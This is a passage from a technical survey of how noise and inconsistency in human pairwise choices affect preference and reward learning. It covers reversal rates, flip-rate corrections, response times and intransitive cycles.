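Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, also found that choices became more orderly without feedback. Their 308 participants saw 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times each, and could postpone a choice at a small expected cost. By the last round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice the share in the first round. Repeating questions can therefore change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A user who keeps seeing the same pairs may adopt a shortcut for answering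 them, which may not reflect how they choose between new replies.

### Repeated survey questions

Jenke and King measured how often people reversed their choices in 53 online surveys over three years. In the typical survey, people chose between two political candidates described by lists of attributes, answered several similar questions, and then saw the first question again. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice.

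On average, 23.0% of respondents changed their answer. Similarly, in a survey from 1948, between 11% and 33% of respondents changed their reported vote choice within a month. If every respondent has the same utility gap between the two options, a reversal rate of 23% corresponds in the logistic model to a gap of 1.9 and a 0.87 probability of choosing the preferred option. The actual rate is presumably an average over many people with firm preferences and some who are close to indifferent.

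The reversal rate depends heavily on the question and on the attention people give it. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question asking for their views on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. Among people answering the same candidate question, those who spent about two seconds on it were no more consistent than chance. The rate fell to about 22% among those who took ten seconds, and more time made no difference. Attention seems to cause this improvement, because randomly assigned time limits had a similar effect. The rate was about 50% with a two-second limit and 26% with a six-second limit.

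A user who chooses between two long replies in two seconds may have seen that one was obviously bad, or may have read neither. Quick answers to easy choices are unusually reliable, so giving all quick answers less weight in the update for θ would discount some reliable answers along with the careless ones.

### Repeated judgments of AI replies

There is much less evidence on how consistently people judge AI replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two replies to each, one written with stored information about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

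| First judgment | Same reply preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The reversal rate may be lower than the remaining 32%, because participants could also answer "about the same", and some may have switched to that answer rather than to the other reply. The sample is also small, so the standard error of the 68% is at least 5 percentage points, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, though it is in the direction the logistic model predicts. The researchers then used only the 291 pairs with strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

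A larger analysis, in *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compares the ratings that the same person gave to similar rather than identical prompts. It uses human ratings from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. It counts a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they are at least 15 points apart, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

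These percentages don't measure how often people reverse their choices. The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a careful person should rate them differently. A rating can also move by 15 points without changing which of two replies the person prefers.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They selected these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often.

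In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful by 13 points on average. Part of this gap may be mechanical, because if a prompt deserves a rating near 100, random errors can lower it much more than they can raise it. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Why people change their answers

There are four main explanations for reversals, and they make different predictions.

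| Explanation | Where reversals should be common | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Equally on all pairs | Mistakes even when one option is plainly better |
| Closeness to indifference | On pairs with small utility gaps | Fewer reversals and faster answers as the gap grows |
| Deliberate randomisation | Where a mixture appeals more than either option | People choose a coin flip when offered one |
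| Preferences formed while answering | On complex or unfamiliar questions | Answers depend on wording and context, and may settle with practice |

Random error, such as pressing the wrong key, explains only a small part of the inconsistency. The studies that Sanborn and colleagues cite found that people answered inconsistently only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some. If people accidentally reverse each answer with probability ε, the flip rate, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The flip rate in these experiments was therefore about 1% to 3%, far too low to explain a reversal rate of 25%.

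Under the logistic model, people reverse their choices more often when they are closer to indifferent between the options. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues tested this with 103 students in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). They estimated each student's utility function from 20 pairs of lotteries, then used it to predict consistency on 37 other pairs, each shown four times. Across the 37 pairs, average consistency correlated at 0.71 with the average utility gap between the two lotteries. The students were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 16% of new pairs chosen to fill the range between hard and easy, and 1.5% of the easy pairs.

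Individual behaviour was harder to predict. The estimated utility gap explained only about 5% of the variation in how consistent a given student was on a given pair. Some of the rest must come from chance variation in four answers and from error in the estimated gaps, since 20 choices determine a utility function only roughly.

Agranov and Ortoleva had reached the opposite conclusion. In their regressions, the label "hard" predicted inconsistency much better than the difference in expected utility did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the design could not separate these two predictors. The lotteries differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by at most 7.25 in the hard pairs, so the labels already carried most of the information about the size of the difference.

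This criticism is convincing for the hard and easy pairs, but another pair in the same experiment shows that consistency doesn't depend only on the size of the gap. One lottery paid 17 tokens for certain, and the other paid 17 or 18 with equal probability. Their expected values differ by only half a token, yet just 6% of students chose inconsistently when shown the pair three times. The second lottery never pays less than the first, so any plausible taste for money or risk favours it. As with the two answers that differ by one typing error, the options share most of their noise, so a small gap is enough for a reliable choice. Sanborn and colleagues describe models that predict this pattern by drawing a whole utility function at random for each choice, instead of a separate error for each option.

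### Do people randomise on purpose?

People may deliberately vary their answers to hedge between two options. To test this, Agranov and Ortoleva showed seven of the pairs three times in a row and told the students in advance that the questions would repeat. If judgments fluctuate with mood or attention, they should hardly change from one question to the next. But 71% of students were inconsistent at least once, almost always on hard pairs, and in a questionnaire most of those who had varied their answers said they did so deliberately. When the experimenters offered a coin flip for a fee of one token, 29% of students took it at least once.

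Some people do randomise deliberately when the way a question is repeated encourages it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether this also explains reversals when the repetitions are far apart. After the repeated choices, their students could pick an urn with four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and a random draw would decide which lottery they got. A student who had been randomising deliberately should choose an urn that matches their earlier answers, such as one with three balls for the first lottery if they had picked it in three of four showings.

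The students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, and the mixture exactly matched their four earlier choices in only 15% of them. A person who mixes by chance won't always hit the intended proportions in four choices, but about 41% of cases would have matched if the students had drawn each earlier answer independently with the probabilities of their chosen urn. They gave the same answer all four times in 61% of cases, compared with about 25% expected from independent draws, so the students who chose a mixture had mostly not been mixing before.

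Two further experiments suggest that the desire to randomise is usually weak. In one, 225 people could choose a free coin flip and did so for about 5% of pairs. They chose it slightly more often when the experimenters halved all the prizes, which narrowed the utility gaps. In the other, 221 people could pay for a coin flip. They did so 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

### Are preferences formed while people answer?

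People may often have no settled preference to report. On this view, which goes back to work in psychology and political science, a person asked to compare two things forms a judgment from whatever considerations come to mind, so the answer may change if different ones come to mind the next time. The high reversal rates for complex questions and the increase in consistency with practice both fit this account. Ghafouri and colleagues use it to explain the two ratings of the answer about Kanye West, since a neutral reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

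Their 44 cases are weak evidence, however. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot, but they inferred this largely from the content of the prompts. A changed rating looks much the same whether the person had no opinion or didn't read carefully. Agranov and Ortoleva also argue against the idea that people are simply discovering their preferences, because so many students were still inconsistent near the end of the experiment.

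Jenke and King instead think that much of the randomness is intrinsic to human decisions and would remain even if people knew exactly what they preferred. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and asked for votes in four separate offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of a good result in each office, yet 45% of respondents did not follow a consistent rule. The average over eight such experiments was 50.5%. This shows that people don't always choose the option they have been told is probably better, but those who split their votes may have randomised deliberately to hedge.

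They also report that people reverse their choices less often when the options differ more, but the effect is too small to explain most of the instability. This doesn't necessarily contradict Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, because how different two options look is only a rough guide to how far apart they are in one person's utility, and the lottery experiments estimated each person's utility separately.

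On balance, the evidence suggests that people reverse their choices between gambles mainly because they are nearly indifferent, with random error contributing a little. Deliberate randomisation matters mostly when people know that a question will be repeated. Preferences formed while answering probably matter more for long replies and questions about values, but no experiment has separated the four explanations for AI replies. A useful experiment would repeat pairs with a range of utility gaps, estimate those gaps from each person's other choices, and vary the time between repetitions.

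### Order and wording

The order of questions seems to matter little. Spicer and colleagues repeated a series of gambles, sometimes in the same order and sometimes in a different one. People were no more consistent when the order was the same, though they should have been if earlier questions strongly influenced later answers.

A habit of picking the option on one side of the screen can make a user look more consistent when pairs are repeated in the same layout. Suppose a user slightly prefers reply A, with a utility gap of 0.5, and also tends to pick whatever is on the left, which adds 0.5 to the utility of the left-hand reply. The user picks A 73% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. If the system repeats the pair with A on the left both times, the reversal rate is 39%, compared with 47% for a user with the same preference but no such habit. Swapping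 the replies on the repeat raises the rate to 50%, so a consistency test should include some swapped repeats. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues balanced the positions of their lotteries so that a preference for one side would not look like a preference for one lottery.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a well-known example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate. People also sometimes choose one option over another but rate the other higher, so a system that combines choices with numerical ratings may receive conflicting evidence even from a user who answers each type of question consistently.

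Ghafouri and colleagues found similar effects in PluriHarms. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from ordinary noise.

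Better wording doesn't necessarily make people more consistent. Jenke and King compared four older questions from a national election survey with improved versions. Reversals became slightly more common for two questions and slightly less common for the other two, but no change was statistically significant. Showing people the same leading question before both answers made no clear difference either.

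These results are compatible with strong wording effects, because a phrase that pushes both answers in the same direction need not change how often they agree. For example, a user may consistently pick the longer reply when asked which is more helpful, but consistently pick the shorter one when asked which they would rather read.

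## What does noise in the answers do to the estimate?

When people reverse a choice, it is usually on a pair where they are nearly indifferent. They also reverse a few choices on easy pairs because of slips, such as tapping the wrong reply. The logistic model allows for reversals on close pairs but has no term for slips, so each slip counts as strong evidence about the user's tastes.

### Lower choice sharpness

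A system that assumes the choice sharpness β is 1 estimates βθ rather than the preference vector θ. Noisier answers correspond to a lower β, which shortens the estimated vector but doesn't change its direction, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

Halving β halves the effective gap, which replaces the odds with their square root. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a simulated annotator labels a pair correctly 90% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 75%, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1. The paper's method uses comparisons to correct a flawed scoring rule for watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Raising the noise by 10% did no harm there, but doubling it made the resulting behaviour worse.

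The information matrix shows how many more answers a noisier user must give. Take a direction at right angles to θ in which the difference vectors have a typical size s. When gaps are small, p(1 − p) is close to ¼ whatever the sharpness, so n answers contribute information of about ns²/4 and the estimate has a standard error of 2/(s√n) in that direction. The estimate itself has length β‖θ‖, so it points away from θ by an angle of roughly

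2 / (s√n · β‖θ‖) radians.

Halving β doubles this angle. Because the angle shrinks as 1/√n, the system then needs four times as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

The penalty is smaller when gaps are wide, because lower sharpness then moves the probabilities towards one half, so each answer contributes more curvature. With 20 features, Gaussian differences of variance 1, and βθ of length 2, reaching a typical error of 17 degrees takes about 350 answers. Halving β raises this to about 1,020, or 2.9 times as many. The factor approaches 2 for extremely consistent users.

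Online updates with a constant step size η have the same problem. The steady error of each weight depends on η and not on the user's sharpness β. If β is halved, η must be a quarter as large to keep the same directional accuracy, and the estimate then takes about four times as long to settle when gaps are small.

### Flips unrelated to the gap

Now suppose that a slip reverses each answer with probability ε, however easy the pair. The recorded answer is 1 if the user meant the first option and didn't slip, or meant the second and did:

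P(y = 1) = (1 − ε)σ(z) + ε(1 − σ(z)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z).

The table compares flips with reduced sharpness.

| Utility gap z | No extra noise | β = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.805 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.900 |

As the gap widens, the probability still approaches 1 with reduced sharpness, but with flips it never exceeds 1 − ε. No value of β reproduces the last column, so ordinary logistic regression can only approximate it, which it does by shortening the vector.

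Flips shorten the fitted vector by a larger fraction when the user's gaps are larger. If the gaps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a flip rate of 10% makes the best-fitting vector 26% too short. With a standard deviation of 2 it is 36% too short, and with 4 it is more than half too short. Even for a user whose only errors are the flips, a 10% flip rate limits the fitted gaps to a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the estimate doesn't show how consistent the most consistent users are.

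The gradient update shows why. At an estimated gap of 4, a pick of the expected option has a surprise of 0.018 and a pick of the other option has a surprise of −0.982, so the second moves the estimate 55 times as far. Under the model, such reversals happen 1.8% of the time, and at that rate the steps cancel on average. If 10% of answers are flipped, reversals happen 11.4% of the time. The average surprise is then −0.096, so the updates keep shrinking the estimated gap even when it is already correct. The updates also get noisier, since the average squared surprise rises from 0.018 to 0.111. At a gap of zero, both answers are equally likely, so flips change neither average.

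### When the direction survives

Random flips don't change the direction of the best fit if the difference vectors are spread symmetrically around the origin in every direction. Any candidate vector can be written as cθ + v, where v is perpendicular to θ, and its predicted gap for a pair is cz + v·x. The recorded answer depends on x only through z, and for any given z the symmetry makes v·x average to zero. Since log loss is convex in the gap, adding v·x to cz can't lower the expected loss, so cθ does at least as well as the candidate. The best c is positive as long as ε is below one half.

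*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) traces this result to Brillinger (1982) and Li and Duan (1989). The argument doesn't use the exact form of the choice probability, so it also applies when the assumed curve is wrong in other ways, such as when a logistic model is fitted to choices with Thurstone's Gaussian noise.

Without the symmetry, even random flips can change the direction of the estimate. Suppose the user's vector is (4, 1) and every pair differs by one unit in a single feature. With 10% flips, the user seems to pick the better option 88.6% of the time when the first feature differs and 68.5% of the time when the second does. The best fit is then about (2.05, 0.78), so the first weight shrinks by about half and the second by less than a quarter. An option that is one unit ahead on the first feature and three units behind on the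 second has a true advantage of 4 − 3 = 1. Its fitted advantage is 2.05 − 2.33 = −0.28, so the system recommends the wrong option. Halving β would have shrunk both weights by the same factor, to (2, 0.5), and kept the ranking correct.

Flips that depend on the features can do more damage. Suppose a user always answers according to θ, but slips reverse the answers on exactly those pairs where θ disagrees with another vector u. The recorded answers are then the same as those of a user with vector u. Luo and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which flips become more likely along a feature the user doesn't care about. With Gaussian features, the flips again did not distort the direction of the estimate. With skewed features, the average angle between the estimate and θ was 9 degrees with clean answers, 16 degrees at a flip rate of 10%, and 37 degrees at 30%.

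### A ceiling on accuracy

Noise also limits how well any system can predict the next choice, even one that knows θ exactly. For a pair on which the user picks their more likely option with probability m, the best possible prediction is right with probability m. Two independent answers to the pair agree with probability

a = m² + (1 − m)² = 1 − 2m(1 − m),

and solving for m gives m = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

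Real pairs differ in difficulty, so a and m are averages. Because the square root is concave, variation in a between pairs can only lower the average m for a given average a. If independent repeats agree at rate a overall, no predictor's accuracy can therefore exceed (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The ceiling on accuracy is also at least a, since m is at least m² + (1 − m)² whenever m is at least one half.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same reply three days later 68% of the time. This puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 68% and 80%. The ceiling is (1 + √0.36)/2 = 80% if every pair is equally hard, and 68% if the user is certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. The small sample widens the range further. An agreement rate of 58% would lower the upper limit to 70%, and a rate of 78% would raise it to 87%.

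A measured accuracy of 74% may be very good when the answers are noisy. If each answer matches the user's true preference 80% of the time, a vector that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded choices. Estimating the 80% from repeated questions assumes that the repeated answers are independent, so users who repeat answers from memory make the highest achievable accuracy look higher than it is.

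### How much an answer can reveal

The same noise limits how much the system learns from each answer. If the user picks the better option with probability m, the answer carries at most

1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m) bits.

The information per answer is 1 bit for a user who is always right, 0.53 bits for one who is right 90% of the time, 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.19 bits at 75%. When m is near ½, the information is roughly proportional to the square of m − ½. Halving the sharpness on close pairs halves m − ½, so each answer gives a quarter of the information. This agrees with the fourfold increase in answers found above.

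A system needs about 10 bits of information to single out one of 1,000 equally plausible preference vectors. That takes at least 10 questions if every answer is right. If answers are right 80% of the time, each carries at most 0.28 bits, so it takes at least 36 questions. No choice of pairs or learning rule can get below this limit, and a real system will need more, because an answer carries the full 0.28 bits only if both options seemed equally likely to be chosen before the user answered.

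### Experiments with simulated noise

Learning can succeed even with high error rates. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced the human judge with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and used the Bradley-Terry model to sample its choice in each of 300,000 pairs of replies. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these comparisons, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies, and scored the picks with the original judge.

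Without noise, the improvement over an average reply grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise the trend was the same, though for the smallest model this curve explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2% without noise. The theorem guarantees the same growth rate in both cases, but with a smaller constant when the labels are noisy.

Bradley-Terry noise reversed a third of the labels, but mainly on pairs whose two options the user values almost equally, where a wrong label adds little false information. Reversing the same share of labels at random would have shrunk the fitted vector to less than a third of its length.

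*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested random flips of human choices between chatbot replies, using two networks with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller network and 33% in the larger. The linear model with Gaussian features predicts that the margin halves at 16% when gaps have a standard deviation of 2, and never above 25%, so it describes the smaller network better. Accuracy hardly changed, so a designer who monitors only accuracy would miss most of the effect. In the smaller network, flipping 10% of choices lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30%.

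The flips also made the ranking somewhat worse. When Wu used the corrupted networks to choose the best of up to 64 replies, the improvement shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%, though the networks' scores for the chosen replies kept rising. Networks trained on pure noise tended to rank replies by length.

Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the networks learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins did much less harm. The linear theory predicts the opposite for a preference vector on fixed Gaussian features. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps would make the fitted vector point away from θ, and reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps would shorten it by only about a tenth if gaps have a standard deviation of 2. The reason for the difference is unclear, so Wu's result is a poor guide to which errors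 matter in a linear model.

### Smaller steps and averaging

Smaller steps and averaging make the estimate fluctuate less, but the average still converges to the shortened vector. Both also require θ to stay fixed while the answers accumulate.

*Stochastic Iterative Methods for Online Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Jarman, Kassab and colleagues, 2024) shows that a method whose steps are too large can fail on noisy answers. The basic method gives each item a score and, whenever a comparison contradicts the current scores, moves them just far enough to agree with it. In simulations with 20 items, this recovered the exact ranking from clean comparisons but broke down when there were any flipped comparisons. A more cautious version skipped every update that would have changed the positions of four or more items, and it stayed fairly close to the true ranking. This limit slows the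 method while its scores are still far from the true ranking. The method makes no progress if the limit is too low, and does as badly as the basic version if it is too high.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the designer knows ε, there are two simple ways to correct the loss. One is to use the true probability of the recorded answer, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), in the log loss. Luo and colleagues attribute this approach to Copas, who published it in 1988. The other, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes under the name robust DPO, keeps the ordinary log loss ℓ but combines its values for the recorded answer and the opposite one:

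[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded) − ε ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the possible flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the answer the user meant to give, because the terms for the opposite answer cancel. In the gradient update, the correction replaces y with (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, picking the first option counts as 1.125 instead of 1, and picking the second counts as −0.125 instead of 0.

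The two corrections treat surprising answers very differently. The table gives the size of the factor that multiplies ηx for ε = 0.1. The gap is the estimated utility of the chosen option minus that of the other.

| Gap in favour of the chosen option | Plain update | Unbiased loss | Flip likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.143 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.006 | 0.430 |
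| −4 | 0.982 | 1.107 | 0.124 |
| −8 | 1.000 | 1.125 | 0.003 |

The flip likelihood nearly ignores an answer that contradicts a confident prediction, because a slip is the most plausible explanation. This keeps wrong answers from pulling a good estimate off course, but it can also prevent correct answers from fixing a bad one. The loss is also no longer convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. The unbiased loss stays convex and corrects for the flips by exaggerating every answer. Its noise grows as ε approaches one half, where its denominator reaches zero and the answers contain no information.

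A designer rarely knows the flip rate ε, and can estimate it from the data only if it is known to be below one half, because reversing θ and replacing ε by 1 − ε gives the same probabilities. The evidence comes mainly from pairs with wide gaps, where people rarely choose the option they like less except by a slip. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimated that about 5% of 3,504 labels were reversed when materials researchers compared crystals. The researchers disagreed with a simple numerical score on 21% of votes, so slips could account for only about a quarter of that disagreement. This estimate depends on the model being right, since a choice based on something the features leave out also looks like a slip.

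### Deciding which answers to distrust

Luo and colleagues give each answer its own reliability weight. Their method starts from an ordinary fit, lowers the weight of answers that strongly contradict it, refits, and repeats. It fully trusts an answer with weight 1, ignores one with weight ½, and reverses one with weight 0. They compared this method with the two corrections above in simulations with 10 or 50 Gaussian features and 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. The table shows the estimate's error as a share of the length of θ.

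| Flip rate | Plain logistic regression | Unbiased loss | Flip likelihood | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

When some answers are flipped, all three remedies improve the estimate a great deal, and by similar amounts. Almost all of the improvement is in the length of the vector. Averaged over the four positive flip rates, every method, including the plain fit, gave an estimate 21 to 22 degrees away from θ, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the clean answers. A system that only ranks options would therefore gain little from the correction when flips are random and features are Gaussian.

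The experiment also gave the remedies an advantage, because each one's settings could be chosen using a set of clean answers, which a system learning one user's tastes doesn't have. In the row with no flips, the two corrections do worse than plain logistic regression because they assume a positive flip rate.

Even with the true θ, a system often can't tell a flipped answer from an honest one. If 10% of answers are flipped, an answer favoring the option whose utility is lower by 4 has an 86% probability of being a flip. That probability falls to 45% when the utility gap is 2 and 23% when it is 1. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip among n answers requires gaps of at least order log n.

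In their test on a real language model, the method flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged were flips, but it still helped. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons and measured how often an automated judge preferred its replies to those of a model trained normally on the unflipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's replies 34.5% of the time after ordinary training, 40.0% with the unbiased loss given the true flip rate, and 55.1% with reliability weights. With no added flips, the figure for reliability weights was still 52.8%, so part of their advantage doesn't depend on the artificial noise.

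Slips may also be more common on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair, which works only if the model of the flips is right. Showing each pair in random order is a simpler remedy for slips that depend on an option's position. If the user slips more often towards the left-hand reply, random order turns these errors into ordinary flips at the average rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for labels already collected.

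### Strength of preference and response time

A system can also ask the user how much better the chosen option is. An answer of "much better" or "slightly better" shows roughly how strong the preference is, provided the user applies the labels consistently. Graded answers also remain useful with a good deal of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on graded answers and replaced half the training labels with random ones. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of reply pairs, fell from 84% to 76%.

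Response times give similar information without an extra question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for the two options drifts at a speed equal to the utility gap z, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at b or −b. The probability of picking the first option is then σ(2bz), so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 2b. The average decision time is

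tanh(bz) · b/z,

or b² when the gap is zero. With b = 1, the user picks the better option 98.2% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 4. The choices hardly distinguish these gaps, but the average decision time halves, from 0.48 to 0.25. Times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where choices reveal least.

Decision times can also help distinguish a user with strong tastes from one who answers carefully, which choices alone cannot do. Logistic regression on the choices estimates 2bθ. If choices are coded as 1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals z/b, so a linear regression on these ratios estimates θ/b. Together the two estimates determine both the length of θ, which reflects the strength of the user's tastes, and b, which reflects how carefully the user answers.

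This depends on strong assumptions. The estimator averages several answers to the same pair, and the system must know how long the user takes to read the options and press the button, which the model treats as constant. Not knowing this time does little harm in the paper's simulations, but they still assume it is the same for every pair. For two long chatbot replies, reading time probably makes up most of the response time and varies with the replies' length. A fast answer may also come from someone who read neither reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews the evidence that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, but a system would need some way to check that users were paying attention before it relied on response times.

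### Repeat the question or ask a new one?

Repeated questions let a system test the length of its estimate without relying on the features. If 68% of repeats agree and the pairs are equally hard, the user picks the better option 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. A vector that predicts much wider gaps on those pairs is too long. But repeats can't separate β from the length of θ.

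For learning θ itself, asking about a new pair is usually better than repeating an old one. If each answer is right 80% of the time, three answers to the same pair carry at most 0.59 bits about which option the user prefers, while three answers to different pairs can carry up to 0.83 bits about θ. Repeats also limit the estimate when features outnumber answers, because 50 answers to 25 pairs span half as many directions as answers to 50 different pairs. The estimate can then capture only half as much of a randomly oriented θ.

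## What is learned when no fixed vector fits the user?

A user can answer every repeated question the same way and still fit no preference vector. Suppose someone always picks a short answer over a medium one, a medium one over a long one, and a long one over a short one. More answers reduce the imprecision caused by noise, but with this user they only make it clearer that the model is wrong.

### Cycles

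No utility function can produce a cycle in which the user picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. These preferences would require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply the impossible result u(A) > u(A).

The proof doesn't depend on the features, so better features don't help, and neither does a neural network that scores each option separately. Suppose the user picks the favoured option 70% of the time in each pair of the cycle, and the system shows the three pairs equally often. The best fit then gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693 per answer, compared with 0.611 for the user's actual probabilities, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce the difference.

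A user's choices can also violate the model when their preferences contain no cycle. The model's log odds for a pair equal the utility gap, and gaps cancel around any loop of options, so the log odds around the loop must add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if this holds for every loop, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly. The condition is strict because, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out, n options have n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free scores. With ten options, nine scores must reproduce 45 probabilities.

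Preferences can form a cycle when people compare options on whatever stands out. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), the user has a single fixed preference vector but applies only some of its weights to each pair, depending on which features are salient. Suppose three replies are scored on clarity, examples and humour, with A = (3, 2, 0), B = (0, 3, 2) and C = (2, 0, 3), and the user gives each feature a weight of 1. Each reply has a utility of 5, so a user who considered every feature would be indifferent. But if the user looks only at the feature that differs most, A beats B by 3 on clarity, B beats C by 3 on examples, and C beats A by 3 on humour. In each pair, the user picks the favoured reply 95% of the time.

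Researchers have reported cycles in animal dominance, competitive games and human judgments, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). Xing looked for them in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where sampling noise was the only cause. In 0.8% of the simulations, the share reached 4.2%. The cycles are probably real, but they hardly matter for prediction. After a correction for noise, the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote.

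These votes also come from many people, and pooling them can create cycles that no single voter's preferences contain. If three users rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Arena result is therefore weak evidence of how often one person's choices form a cycle.

### Context effects and combinations of features

A context effect occurs when the options on display change the user's weights. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) gives the example of a diner who chooses restaurants by price, speed of service and wine selection. The diner's usual weights are (−1, 1, 1), but among expensive restaurants wine matters more and speed matters less.

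For example, suppose the diner's weights on price, speed and wine list are (−1, 1 − m, 1 + m), where m is the average price of the two restaurants and zero is the typical price. The two restaurants cost the same, but the first is one unit faster and its wine list is one unit worse, so x = (0, 1, −1). If both are cheap, with m = −1, the weights are (−1, 2, 0) and the gap is 2. If both are expensive, with m = 1, the weights are (−1, 0, 2) and the gap is −2. The diner picks the faster restaurant 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. A fixed vector gives the same prediction in both cases because x is the same.

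The standard update can learn this effect if the designer adds m times the speed difference and m times the wine difference as two extra entries of x. The log loss stays convex, and the correct weights on the new entries are −1 and 1. But the designer has to know which effects to include. Including them all, so that the average of every feature can change every weight, adds d² weights for d features, or 400 for 20 features.

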